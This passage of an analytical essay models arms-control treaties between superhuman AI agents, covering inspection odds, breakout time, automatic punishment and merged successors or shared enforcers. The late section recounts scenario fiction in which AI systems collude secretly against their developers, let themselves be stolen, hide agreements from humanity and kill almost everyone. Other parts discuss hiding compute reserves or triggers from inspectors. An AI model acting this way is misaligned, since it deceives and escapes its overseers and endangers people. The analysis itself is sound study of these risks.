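| Sites inspected | Chance of finding a violation at any of 10 sites | Chance if everything is at one site |
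|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 300 | 97% | 30% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 50% |

Random inspections are good at catching widespread violations but poor at catching concentrated ones. Physical searches are better at finding concentrated violations, since one large site gives off more heat and needs more power than any of ten small ones. B would benefit from using both, because if A spreads out or concentrates its violations to evade one method, they tend to become easier to catch with the other.

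Inspectors are less likely to catch A if they make mistakes. If they recognise a violation only half the time, 100 inspections have about a 40 per cent chance of catching A when it is cheating at ten sites. Inspections also depend on the holdings staying where they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the owner of a declared data centre might move undeclared chips during an inspection, so inspectors need to control movement until they have finished.

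Above all, the calculation assumes that A's hidden sites are on the list. If they aren't, B could inspect all 1,000 and find nothing.

### Why most alarms could be false

Searching widely also produces false alarms. If 1 per cent of a treaty's 10,000 parties cheat, and B's monitoring system detects 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest parties, it would catch 95 cheats and accuse 495 honest parties.

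- Of the 100 cheats, 95 set off an alarm.
- Of the 9,900 honest parties, 495 also set off an alarm.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are true. The system is accurate, but honest parties are so much more common that they cause most of the alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 per cent.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, about 78 per cent of the parties that failed both tests would be cheats. But more cheats would escape detection, because only 90 of the 100 would fail both. An honest agent with an unusual cooling system might also fail both tests for the same reason.

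In a treaty between two agents, the 1 per cent is B's estimate, before the alarm, of the chance that A would cheat. If B had put the chance at 50 per cent, the same alarm would make it 95 per cent sure. Agents with different expectations can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, much as American officials took Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons. B will often punish an honest party if it responds to every alarm by breaking the cap, but waiting for more evidence gives a real cheat more time.

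### When the hider expects inspectors

The sampling calculation treats A's violations as fixed, but A will decide whether to cheat partly by guessing how often B inspects. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The payoffs in the following example are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B inspects | B doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A hides a reserve** | −4, −3 | 1, −10 |

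Neither side can settle on one course of action. If B always inspects, A complies, and B's inspections lower its own payoff without finding anything. If B stops inspecting, A starts to hide a reserve. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. B inspects 20 per cent of the time, which makes A's average payoff from hiding 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as for complying. A hides a reserve 12.5 per cent of the time, which makes B's average payoff −1.25 whether or not it inspects.

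Harsher penalties do not reduce cheating here. If A loses 9 instead of 4 when caught, A cheats exactly as often as before, and B inspects only 10 per cent of the time. A cheats less when inspections are less burdensome for B. If each inspection lowers B's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1, A hides a reserve only 2.5 per cent of the time.

B can do much better if it can bind itself in advance. Suppose B shows A a program that will inspect 21 per cent of the time, whatever happens. A would then lose slightly, on average, by hiding a reserve, so it complies. B's average loss falls from 1.25 to 0.21. Human inspectors can announce a policy like this, but they may be tempted to save money by inspecting less once everyone seems to be complying, whereas a program that A has verified would keep inspecting at the same rate. A must also be unable to predict or influence which inspections take place, so the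 two agents would again need a source of random numbers that both trust.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of sites. If B inspects only those that look suspicious, A has an incentive to hide resources at the others. B can inspect suspicious sites and also pick some at random, so that no site on the list is a completely safe hiding place.

How often B must inspect depends on what A loses by getting caught. If that loss were 0.25 instead of 4, B would have to inspect 80 per cent of the time. If A could use its hidden reserve decisively before B could respond, A would lose nothing by getting caught, and even constant inspection might not deter it.

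## Breakout time and the speed of response

Breakout time is the time A needs, once it starts to violate the cap, to gain an advantage that B can't reverse. B's response time runs from the start of the violation until B's countermeasures take effect. In that time B has to notice the violation, decide what to do and do it. A cap is enforceable only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < breakout time.

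If A can break out in 60 days, and B needs 50 days to detect the violation, 5 to decide and 10 to act, then B's response comes five days too late, even if its inspectors were certain to find the evidence.

### Twelve months for Iran

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used breakout time as their main yardstick. Breakout time was how long Iran would need to produce the roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium required for one bomb. Under an interim agreement from 2013, it would have taken Iran two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The 2015 deal lengthened breakout time to twelve months for more than a decade.

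The deal limited how fast Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. According to the White House fact sheet, reproduced by the journalist Jamie Dupree, Iran would cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. Much of the work of producing bomb material is already done in low-enriched uranium, so a large stock would have let Iran produce that material sooner.

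The twelve-month estimate was cautious because it left out the time Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon. But the estimate covered only the equipment Iran was allowed to keep, and a secret plant could be small. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make a bomb's worth of uranium a year would probably use less than 100 kilowatts. Today, searchers can reliably find data centres that use 10 megawatts or more, which is 100 times that figure.

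Better technology also shortens breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that Iran's planned expansion under the deal would cut breakout time to four months by the thirteenth year. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By November 2024, Iran's breakout time was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

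### The inspectors' deadlines

The IAEA also plans its inspections by comparing two times. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal bomb parts, if it had already prepared everything else. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to detect that material has gone missing. The figures are from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition.

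| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The first goal is three to four times as long as the conversion time. Cochran calls this puzzling because the conversion time is realistic. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors have caught. The state might need seven to ten days, which is too little time for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

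### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection alone may not deter a potential violator. It must also expect to lose more than it gains. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" According to Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), Iklé thought a violator might expect to discourage, evade or absorb the other side's reaction.

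Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. He doubted that these would deter much, because a cheat would come out ahead if undetected and be no worse off if caught. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed.

Iklé's objection is only partly right in the two-agent example. A gets 2 for complying, 3 for cheating undetected and 0 if B catches it and restores the arms race. Being caught therefore leaves A worse off, and B can deter cheating by catching it a third of the time. But if A would do almost as well in a race as under the cap, and values the race at 1.9, B must catch it 91 per cent of the time. If B instead punished A severely enough to leave it with −3, catching it one time in six would be enough, however much A valued the race.

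Iklé wrote that states punishing a violation must be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier military burden and a greater risk of escalation. They may lose their nerve or disagree about whether a violation occurred. Roberts notes that many US allies had come to distrust American evidence of violations, and that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. States not threatened by a violation had little reason to help punish it.

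Two AI agents might decide within seconds, but they would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. A larger group of agents could face the same problem as the allies.

### How long a growing agent needs

Let A and B both hold exactly the permitted amount, *C*. A then starts to double its holdings every *d* months while B keeps to the cap. After *t* months A holds *C* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. If its advantage becomes decisive once it holds *r* times as much as B, its breakout time is

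*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*r*),

where log<sub>2</sub>(*r*) is the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by *r*. If A also has a hidden reserve equal to a fraction *h* of the cap, it starts from *C* × (1 + *h*) and needs only

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*r*/(1 + *h*)).

The human computing industry can serve as the slow case. In 2026 the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from Epoch AI's estimate of roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. A single buyer can grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months.

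The table assumes that a fourfold advantage is decisive.

| Doubling time | No hidden reserve | Reserve of 10% of the cap | Reserve equal to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 18 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 60 days | 56 days | 30 days |
| 1 week | 14 days | 13 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 48 hours | 45 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour 52 minutes | 1 hour |

The doubling time affects breakout time most. A hidden reserve of 10 per cent of the cap shortens breakout by only about a seventh of a doubling, and even a reserve as large as the cap shortens it by only one doubling. But if the reserve alone lifts A to *r* times B's holdings, breakout is immediate.

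Nobody knows how quickly a superhuman agent could double its holdings. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes when they have plenty of food, so physics doesn't rule out very short doubling times. Bacteria are a limited guide, though, because data centres are very different and growth depends on a supply of resources. The decisive ratio is just as uncertain. With a nine-month doubling time, breakout takes about five months if a 1.5-fold advantage is enough and 30 months if A needs a tenfold one.

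In the slow case, B might take three months to notice the violation, one to decide and six to start expanding as fast as A. That is ten months, well within the 18 that A needs to break out. By then A has 2.2 times as much as B. The ratio stays there as long as both grow at the same rate, so B has prevented the breakout but not restored the balance. If A had a hidden reserve equal to the cap, B would be a month too late.

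The formula also assumes that *d* stays the same, but an agent might use its new resources to grow faster. If each doubling took half as long as the last, A would need 13.5 months instead of 18 for its first two, and could in theory double any number of times in the next four and a half months. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, but perhaps too late for B to respond.

### Software and single weapons

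Better software can shorten breakout time without new machines. Suppose A has found a way to do the same work with half the computation, but hasn't used it yet. It can install the improvement everywhere in an afternoon and double its effective holdings. In the slow case, this cuts its breakout time from 18 months to nine. If A has two such improvements ready, it reaches a fourfold advantage as soon as it installs them.

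Steady progress also affects breakout time. If A's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and its software becomes three times as efficient each year, its effective holdings grow 7.5-fold a year, doubling about every four months. Breakout then takes a little over eight months. This assumes that B's software does not improve. If it improves as quickly as A's, only hardware growth counts toward breakout.

Better chips can have a similar effect if the cap doesn't cover what was improved. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A cap on computing speed alone would have missed the remaining gain of almost 1.8-fold.

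The calculation is different for a decisive weapon, because A's total holdings may hardly matter. A might need only one engineered virus, or one flaw in the software that runs B's defences. Breakout time is then the time A needs to finish that project, and any work A did before the treaty shortens it. The project is equivalent to the 25 kilograms of uranium in Iran's case, but the negotiators in Iran's case knew what to count. If the last step is an idea, B may have nothing to measure, and breakout could take only as long as sending a message.

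### Breakout time for an AI pause

A September 2026 proposal for pausing AI development was modeled on the Iran deal. It would set the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted AI systems to gravely dangerous ones. The target is at least two to three years, although human institutions might need only one year to react. The extra time allows for error, since a breakout time estimated at three years might really be one.

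According to the proposal, a limit just below the danger point would be risky. Uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more uranium, but AI systems help researchers build better ones, so the last fifth of the way to the danger point could take much less time than the fifth before it. Regulators would therefore lower the limit if someone published a more efficient method, even if this meant destroying existing models. These times are the author's judgements, and the proposal concerns companies and governments, not agents that do the research themselves.

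In another 2026 analysis, which modelled one state bombing another's AI data centres, even extensive attacks delayed progress by only about one to five years. The victim could make up much of the loss by giving its surviving computers to a single project. The delays are short because the stock of chips grows quickly. If it doubles every nine months, factories will deliver as many chips in the next nine months as already exist. A victim that lost 90 per cent of its chips could replace them in about eight months if its suppliers kept up that pace. If it had to rebuild from the remaining tenth at the same doubling time, it would need about 30 months.

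B's response therefore has to come in time and have a lasting effect. Destroying A's extra machines gains B little if A can rebuild them before B finds a better response.

### Does perfect monitoring make speed irrelevant?

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring can be perfect and gives A no military advantage, a deal is possible even if B could quickly arm itself with a decisive weapon and A's response would be slow and ineffective. They call this conclusion "remarkably counterintuitive" and reason that A loses nothing by signing.

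The argument needs each period in the model to be short, so that B has only a small chance, *λ*, of arming successfully before A can act. Coe and Vaynman state this assumption openly, and the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix let *λ* be as small as necessary. The earlier example, which put invented numbers into their model, shows what happens when it isn't small. A had to detect at least 29 per cent of unsuccessful attempts when *λ* was 0.1, and 70 per cent when it was 0.2. When *λ* is 0.3, the condition becomes

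1.35 × (0.3 + 0.7*τ*) ≥ 1.57,

so the detection probability *τ* would have to be at least 1.23. No probability can be above 1, so no amount of monitoring is enough. Perfect monitoring stops working once *λ* passes about 0.26, which means that B has to need almost four periods, on average, to arm. An average breakout time only slightly longer than A's response time would be much too short, because B might be lucky on its first try.

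The argument fails here because signing does require A to give something up. Without a deal, A in this example acts against B before B can arm. Under the deal A waits, which gives B one attempt before A can respond. When *λ* is 0.3, that attempt is worth 1.57 to B, more than the 1.35 that A can at most threaten to take away.

Coe and Vaynman's claim therefore holds when a response starts promptly but takes a long time to work, since that response would have been just as slow without a deal, but not when the response starts late. A treaty might also slow the response, which the model leaves out. If A has closed its factories to comply with the cap, it will need longer to rearm than if it had never signed.

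A deal is harder to sustain when both agents can arm, because the same gains from the deal must deter both of them. In an example with two equal agents, each gets 4.25 without a deal and 8 if it arms successfully, and the other numbers are as before. With perfect monitoring, a deal can survive a 41 per cent chance per period that arming succeeds if only one agent can arm, but only a 21 per cent chance if both can.

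### Ways to gain time

A lower cap lengthens breakout if A needs a fixed amount of computing for a task such as designing a weapon. Each halving of the cap adds one doubling time, which is nine months for an agent that grows as fast as today's computing industry. If the agent doubles its computing every hour, the parties would have to halve the cap 168 times to gain a week.

If A instead needs to outgrow B by a certain ratio, a lower cap doesn't help, and it makes any hidden reserve proportionally larger. In Fearon's model (*Arming and Arms Races*, 2011), two equal states may keep arming until neither could gain enough from a sudden build-up to justify one. A cap below that level would save them money but leave each more exposed to cheating by the other. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less careful monitoring than a ban, because a few secret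 bombs matter less to a state that already faces a hundred.

The parties could leave a wide margin for error by planning for a breakout time several times longer than they think they need. But they would then have to give up resources that may be harmless, and the agent with the best use for those resources would lose the most.

They could also slow permitted growth, for example by limiting chip factories and power stations as well as chips. If this raised the doubling time from nine to 18 months, A would need three years to gain a fourfold advantage. But both agents would give up years of growth, and any agent outside the treaty would gain on them. The limit would work only if A could not quickly build new factories, so inspectors would also have to monitor the machines used to build them.

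B doesn't have to respond before A breaks out if B can still do serious damage afterwards. During the Cold War, missile submarines made a surprise attack unattractive because they would survive it. A protected reserve also gives B time to wait for better evidence. But B would have to hide the reserve or make it very hard to destroy. If the treaty lets each agent hide a reserve for retaliation, A can use its own to break out. An article in War on the Rocks points out that some arms control depends on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

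The fastest countermeasure would be one already in place. Each agent could install a switch on the other's declared power supplies, which would take effect almost immediately. But whoever used its switch first could disable the other, so each would have a reason to strike first, like Fearon's gunslingers. They could avoid this by wiring the switches so that either one turned off both agents' declared machines. A hidden reserve would then be far more dangerous, because even a small one could be the only thing still running after a switch was used.

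### When punishment is automatic

If breakout takes two hours, B may have no time to weigh the evidence. B could leave the response to a program that punishes any violation as soon as the sensors report one. This would also deal with Iklé's worry, because A could read the program and see that nothing it did after a violation would persuade B to hold back. But the program would also punish A for a false report, and A would have no chance to show that the report was wrong.

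Suppose both agents in the two-agent example are programmed to exceed the cap permanently once they detect a violation. A faulty sensor then reports that A is over the cap.

1. B's program responds by exceeding the cap.
2. A's sensors correctly report that B is over the cap, so A's program exceeds it too.
3. B's sensors now correctly report that A is over the cap.

Both agents were honest, and both now get 0 instead of 2. Repairing the sensor doesn't help, because the violations are real by then. If the programs launch attacks instead, there may be nothing left to repair. This danger doesn't arise in Coe and Vaynman's model, because A sometimes misses a violation but never sees one that didn't happen.

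Faster breakout makes false alarms more common, because B has to check more often. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 5 per cent in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts, and people then investigate the alarms. At that rate, independent monthly checks would produce a false alarm about every 20 months, and hourly checks about every 20 hours. B would need a false-alarm probability of about one in 880,000 per check to average one false alarm a century with hourly checks.

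Shorter punishments limit the damage. Suppose a detected violation makes both agents exceed the cap for one month, after which both return to it. A gains 1 by cheating for a month and loses 2 in the next if B catches it, so cheating doesn't pay as long as B catches it more than half the time. After a false alarm, each agent loses 2 once, instead of 2 every month from then on. The punishment has to hurt B too, because if B alone exceeded the cap, it would get 3 instead of 2 and have a reason to invent violations. But a month of punishment doesn't deter an agent that can win within the month.

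The agents could make only the first, reversible step automatic. For instance, a program could cut power to the disputed machines for a day while both sides examined the evidence. The agents would decide on anything more severe themselves. A false alarm would then mean losing a day's work. Richard Schuster, an arms control researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had a similar aim for nuclear agreements in the early 1960s, when he wrote that a violation should start "at worst, an arms race, not a war".

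This would work against violations at declared sites, where B has a switch to use. It would do little about hidden machines, where the evidence is also likely to be weakest. A third agent that wanted to weaken both A and B could forge signs of a violation to trigger their programs, unless A and B had an enforcer they both trusted to judge whether the alarm was real.

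## Building a joint successor or a shared enforcer

A and B have no enforcer they both trust, but they could build one. They could also build a successor agent to carry out the goals or terms they agree on, and give it their resources. Each would then have to check the new agent thoroughly once, instead of inspecting the other for as long as the agreement lasts.

In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared AI agents with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners must still make sure that managers and staff serve the company and not themselves. Two AI agents could avoid this problem too by building a third agent with a goal they had both agreed on and transferring all their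 information and assets to it.

Dai thought checking the third agent during its construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing agent runs. An existing agent may already have hidden a trigger or stored another version of itself, whereas B can watch every part being put into a new agent. B also no longer has to understand A, because A's intentions stop mattering once A has no means of acting on them.

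B still has to be sure that A has handed over everything, but hidden holdings are a milder problem in a merger than under a cap. Suppose each agent declares 1,000 units of computing power and A has another 1,000 in secret. Under a cap of 1,000, A has twice as much as B. After a merger, A has only its secret 1,000, while the successor has 2,000 and can grow without a cap.

The two agents also need hardware they both trust. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that in decades of arms-control talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it, though each was willing to trust its own chips. A and B could therefore run the successor twice, once on each side's hardware, and let it act only when the results match. But either side could then stop it from acting.

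The hardest requirement is knowing how to build an agent that wants what its builders intend. If A and B train a neural network together, B can watch every step and still not know what goal the network has learned. In *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of a scenario about superhuman AI, Gatlen suggests that an advanced system might delay building even its own successor without strong guarantees about the successor's values. Dai's argument is most convincing for agents whose goals are written as explicit formulas.

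### A goal made from two goals

Dai proposed that the new agent maximise a weighted average of the two original goals. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome serves A and B, the successor would choose whatever gives the highest value of

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is the weight on A's goal. Suppose the successor can use the combined machines in three ways. Sharing is worth 7 to each agent, more than half of 10, because each agent's most valuable projects come first.

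| Use of the machines | Value to A | Value to B | Successor's score if *w* = 0.5 | Successor's score if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Shared | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Everything for B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The successor shares the machines for any *w* between 0.3 and 0.7, including equal weights. With a weight of 0.8, it gives everything to A. B would refuse that weight if each agent could get 4 by continuing to compete.

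A weight means nothing until the agents agree on a scale for their values. A could multiply all its values by ten without changing what it prefers, and a successor with equal weights would then give A everything. The agents could prevent this by setting each agent's best outcome to 10 and its worst to 0.

In some conflicts, no weight is safe even then. If sharing were worth only 5 to each agent, all three uses would score 5 at equal weights, and raising A's weight to 0.51 would give A everything. The agents could toss a coin to choose between a weight slightly above one half and one slightly below. Each would then have an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 5 on average.

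Later events can also upset a fair bargain. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and the successor then makes a discovery that triples the value to A of machines working on A's goal. Giving everything to A now scores 15, while sharing scores 14, so the successor gives B nothing. B might have accepted this risk if it thought such a discovery was equally likely to favour its own goal, but it would probably prefer a guaranteed minimum.

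The two agents may disagree about facts as well as goals, and Dai's message suggested averaging their beliefs too. Andrew Critch has since argued that each agent would expect to do better by betting its share of the merged goal. Suppose A thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and B thinks 30 per cent. They could agree that A's weight will be 0.7 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Each then expects a weight of 0.58, so both accept. If A wins two such bets in a row, its weight rises to about 0.84. Over time, the successor would give more weight to the goals of whichever agent had made better predictions.

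The agents must still agree on which weights to use. Dai has acknowledged that merging replaces courts but not bargaining. Two agents that each insist on a weight of 0.7 for themselves will fail to merge, just as two that each insist on 60 per cent of the computing power will fail to agree on a cap.

### Who hands over first

If A transfers its resources to the joint successor and B keeps its own, A could lose everything. Dai suggested programming the successor to act as A would have acted until B also transfers its resources, and to act as B would have acted if B transfers first. The first agent to transfer then loses nothing, because its resources still serve its own goal. The cooperative terms take effect only when both agents have transferred their resources.

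This works if B can't exploit the transfer of A's weapons and power supplies. A and B could limit the danger by transferring 1 per cent of their holdings at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead of the other. But some holdings, such as a single decisive weapon, can't be divided. The safeguard also depends on the successor knowing whether B has finished. If B transfers everything it has declared but keeps a secret reserve, the successor will start serving both of them.

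### Arrangements short of a merger

Most agents would probably prefer to give up less. The table compares a full merger with four more limited arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who builds it | What the parties must verify | Who holds the resources during the handover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | A and B together | The new agent's goal, and that both sides gave up everything | The new agent, which acts for whoever has transferred so far | It pursues the wrong goal, or one side keeps a reserve |
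| Successor bound to a treaty | A and B together | That it will carry out the written terms | The successor holds what the treaty covers, and A and B keep the rest | The terms miss something important |
| Verifier | A and B, human institutions, or an agent that others already trust | That it is honest and can't be fooled | A and B keep everything except what they pay it | An agent deceives it, or it costs too much |
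| Enforcer | A and B, or a larger group | That it will punish violations and do nothing else | A and B keep their resources, and the enforcer receives weapons or switches | It punishes an honest party, or seizes power |
| Network of intermediaries | Nobody, since it grows from existing trust | Each link in the chain | Every agent keeps its own | An intermediary lies, or charges too much |

A successor bound by a treaty could give B the guaranteed minimum that a merged goal lacks. For example, A and B could give it all their chip factories and instruct it to supply each of them with exactly 1,000 units of computing power. It would not need to know what either wanted the computing power for. However, the agents would have to write down the terms in advance, and a superhuman successor might carry them out in a way neither expected. A rule about chips might also become useless if someone invented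 another way to compute.

The verifier would only judge whether agents mean to keep their promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents might accept it more readily than an enforcer, because they need only believe that they would benefit from being able to make credible promises. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. Ideally, the verifier would have no goals of its own. The essay also suggests giving it some basic rules against aggression, so that agents couldn't use it to make their threats more credible.

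A verifier would have to be far more capable than the agents it judged, though nobody knows by how much, and it would have to become more capable whenever they did. People can't read even a worm's nervous system, so the verifier would probably rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

Such a verifier fits badly with a resource cap. If A and B each hold 1,000 units and the verifier needs ten times as much as either, it would hold 10,000 of the 12,000 units, or 83 per cent. An arrangement meant to prevent any agent from becoming dominant would have created a dominant machine, and A and B would have to be sure that neither could ever take control of it. The essay's main concern is that the verifier could take more resources than the agreements it makes possible are worth. It adds that agents might need a verifier only during an early, unstable period,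 after which most of the valuable agreements would be in place.

An enforcer has to detect violations, judge the evidence and punish in time, but it doesn't need to know what the agents are thinking. It faces the same deadlines an agent would face if it enforced the agreement itself. Its advantage is that it doesn't gain from a false accusation, whereas a rival might. If one enforcer controls the switches on both agents' power supplies, neither agent can use a switch to attack the other. But the enforcer must be strong enough to defeat any agent that resists, including one with a hidden reserve.

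Agents could also rely on others they already partly trust. In the essay's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a common history. A and C don't trust each other, but they can verify an agreement through B.

Trust weakens as the chain gets longer. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and errors are independent, two links are 81 per cent reliable and five are only 59 per cent. The agent in the middle also gains bargaining power. Suppose an agreement between A and C is worth 6 and they can't make it without B. The Myerson value, a formula for dividing gains when only some parties can communicate, gives each of the three 2. If A and C trusted each other, they would get 3 each. The essay concedes that this simple model may not lead to a practical system, and two agents with no third party can't use it at all.

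### Would AI agents coordinate better than people?

People rarely merge their interests this completely, and they often fail to keep much simpler agreements. Dai argues that AI agents will do better because they can merge and because their designs could vary far more than human minds do. He reasons that some of those designs must be much better at coordination, and that developers or competition will favour them because coordination is so useful.

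The economist Robin Hanson found it implausible that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He pointed out that many things besides goals affect coordination, and even agents with identical values could coordinate badly. Dai replied that most of the losses he sees in practice come from people wanting different things. Large companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking, infighting and the supervision needed to limit them.

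Hanson is right, since two agents with the same goal can still have different information or choose clashing plans. But this matters less for arms limitation than for running an economy, because A and B mainly fear deliberate cheating. Sharing a goal removes the reason to cheat, even if it leaves them somewhat disorganised. The harder question is whether they could come to share a goal and prove that they do.

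The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they could do this easily. An agent may behave as though it is maximising something without containing a separate part that specifies what. Its goal might be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can extract. Dai answered that the agents wouldn't have to write their goals as formulas. They could find the parts of their networks that score outcomes, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the scores. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to set the weights. B would also need to know that A had supplied the part it really used, not one designed to get a better deal.

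If some agents' goals can't be separated from the rest of the agent, Dai expects other agents with separable goals to be nearly as intelligent and to win in the long run, because they can merge. This argument assumes a varied population of agents and enough time for selection, but the first few superhuman agents might have to settle their rivalry before selection could take place. Cooperation is also not always an advantage, because an agent that takes the benefits without contributing its share may do better. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, but whether agents would have such a mechanism is the point in dispute.

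Ngo also thought that AI agents might find coordination harder than people do. A person has only one body, which makes it difficult to stay anonymous or hide from punishment, whereas a program can copy itself to another continent and break its promises there. AI agents may also differ from one another much more than people do, which would make them harder to predict. Dai answered with his general argument about the range of possible designs, which doesn't deal with copying directly. But a copy is only dangerous if it can get hardware to run on, so Ngo's objection is about as strong as the case that hardware can be concealed.

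Copying can also make coordination easier. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai suggests that copies of a single AI system could take over work that many companies now divide among themselves, and that they would coordinate more easily even if the system had no explicit goal to merge. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* similarly predicts that AI systems will pass on skills by sharing parts of their networks, as easily as copying a file. A reader wondered whether this would still work once systems learn continuously and become less alike. Both ideas apply best to agents that began as the same system, but the agents that most need an arms limit are likely to have separate origins.

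### Consensus-1

Two published scenarios describe AI systems that build an enforcer. Both are carefully reasoned fiction, so they can show how the parts of an arrangement might fit together but are not evidence that it would work. *AI 2027* was developed by repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until the story reached an ending. In its worse ending, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an apparent peace treaty between their countries that is really a deal between the systems themselves. Together they build Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

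The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which Agent-4, an American system with goals of its own, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and makes a secret deal with China's leading system. The two run hundreds of thousands of copies throughout the same company and come to depend on each other. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can yet, so they need no enforcer.

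That changes when they face Elara-3, an American system that serves its developers. Any of the three might soon become strong enough to defeat the others, so dependence is no longer enough. The three systems agree to divide space beyond Earth, with 50 per cent for the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, and 25 per cent each for Agent-4 and for Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. They then design Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI and this division of space, which they hide from most of humanity.

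The agreement is most exposed to cheating before its enforcer, Consensus-1, exists. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need almost a year to make enough chips that run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that less than 5 per cent of the original total remains hidden. But with only about a tenth still running, a hidden 5 per cent would be around half as large as the computing power inspectors could see.

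Agent-4 and Deep-2 get a larger share than their strength would justify, because they have weapons and are more willing than Elara-3 to risk a war. An enforcer preserves whatever division the parties agreed on, including one that a party obtained by threats. Agents that expected to build such an enforcer would have a strong reason to arm first. Gatlen doubts that the deal in *AI 2027* would happen, because the Chinese system there is much weaker than its American counterpart and the two would struggle to negotiate.

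The writers at the AI Futures Project acknowledge how uncertain the ending is. In the scenario, the three systems are not entirely confident that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals. The lead writer thought it just as plausible that the deal would collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. He tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. Because he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, he could not tell whether the problems reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination. A colleague found the treaty a little too quick and too optimistic.

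### One ruler or several parties?

Dai concluded in 2008 that any society of AI agents might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. He saw one possible obstacle for agents that can't build a successor but can rewrite their own goals. Each would need a trusted third party to confirm that the other had rewritten its goals, and the last two agents would have no third party.

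A full merger leaves no rivals whose arms need limiting, so it isn't really an arms-limitation agreement. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly says that a world with an enforcer able to punish everyone no longer has several independent powers in any meaningful sense. A reader asked whether building the verifier would also amount to creating a singleton. If the verifier needs most of the world's computing power, the answer depends entirely on how reliably it keeps to its task.

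The boundary between a group of agents bound by a treaty and a single agent may not be sharp. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo suggests that it can be useful to think of many cooperating agents as one. Millions of people who learned from each other took over the world from the chimpanzees, which no single human could have done. Agents bound by a treaty could look like a single power to outsiders while still disagreeing among themselves.

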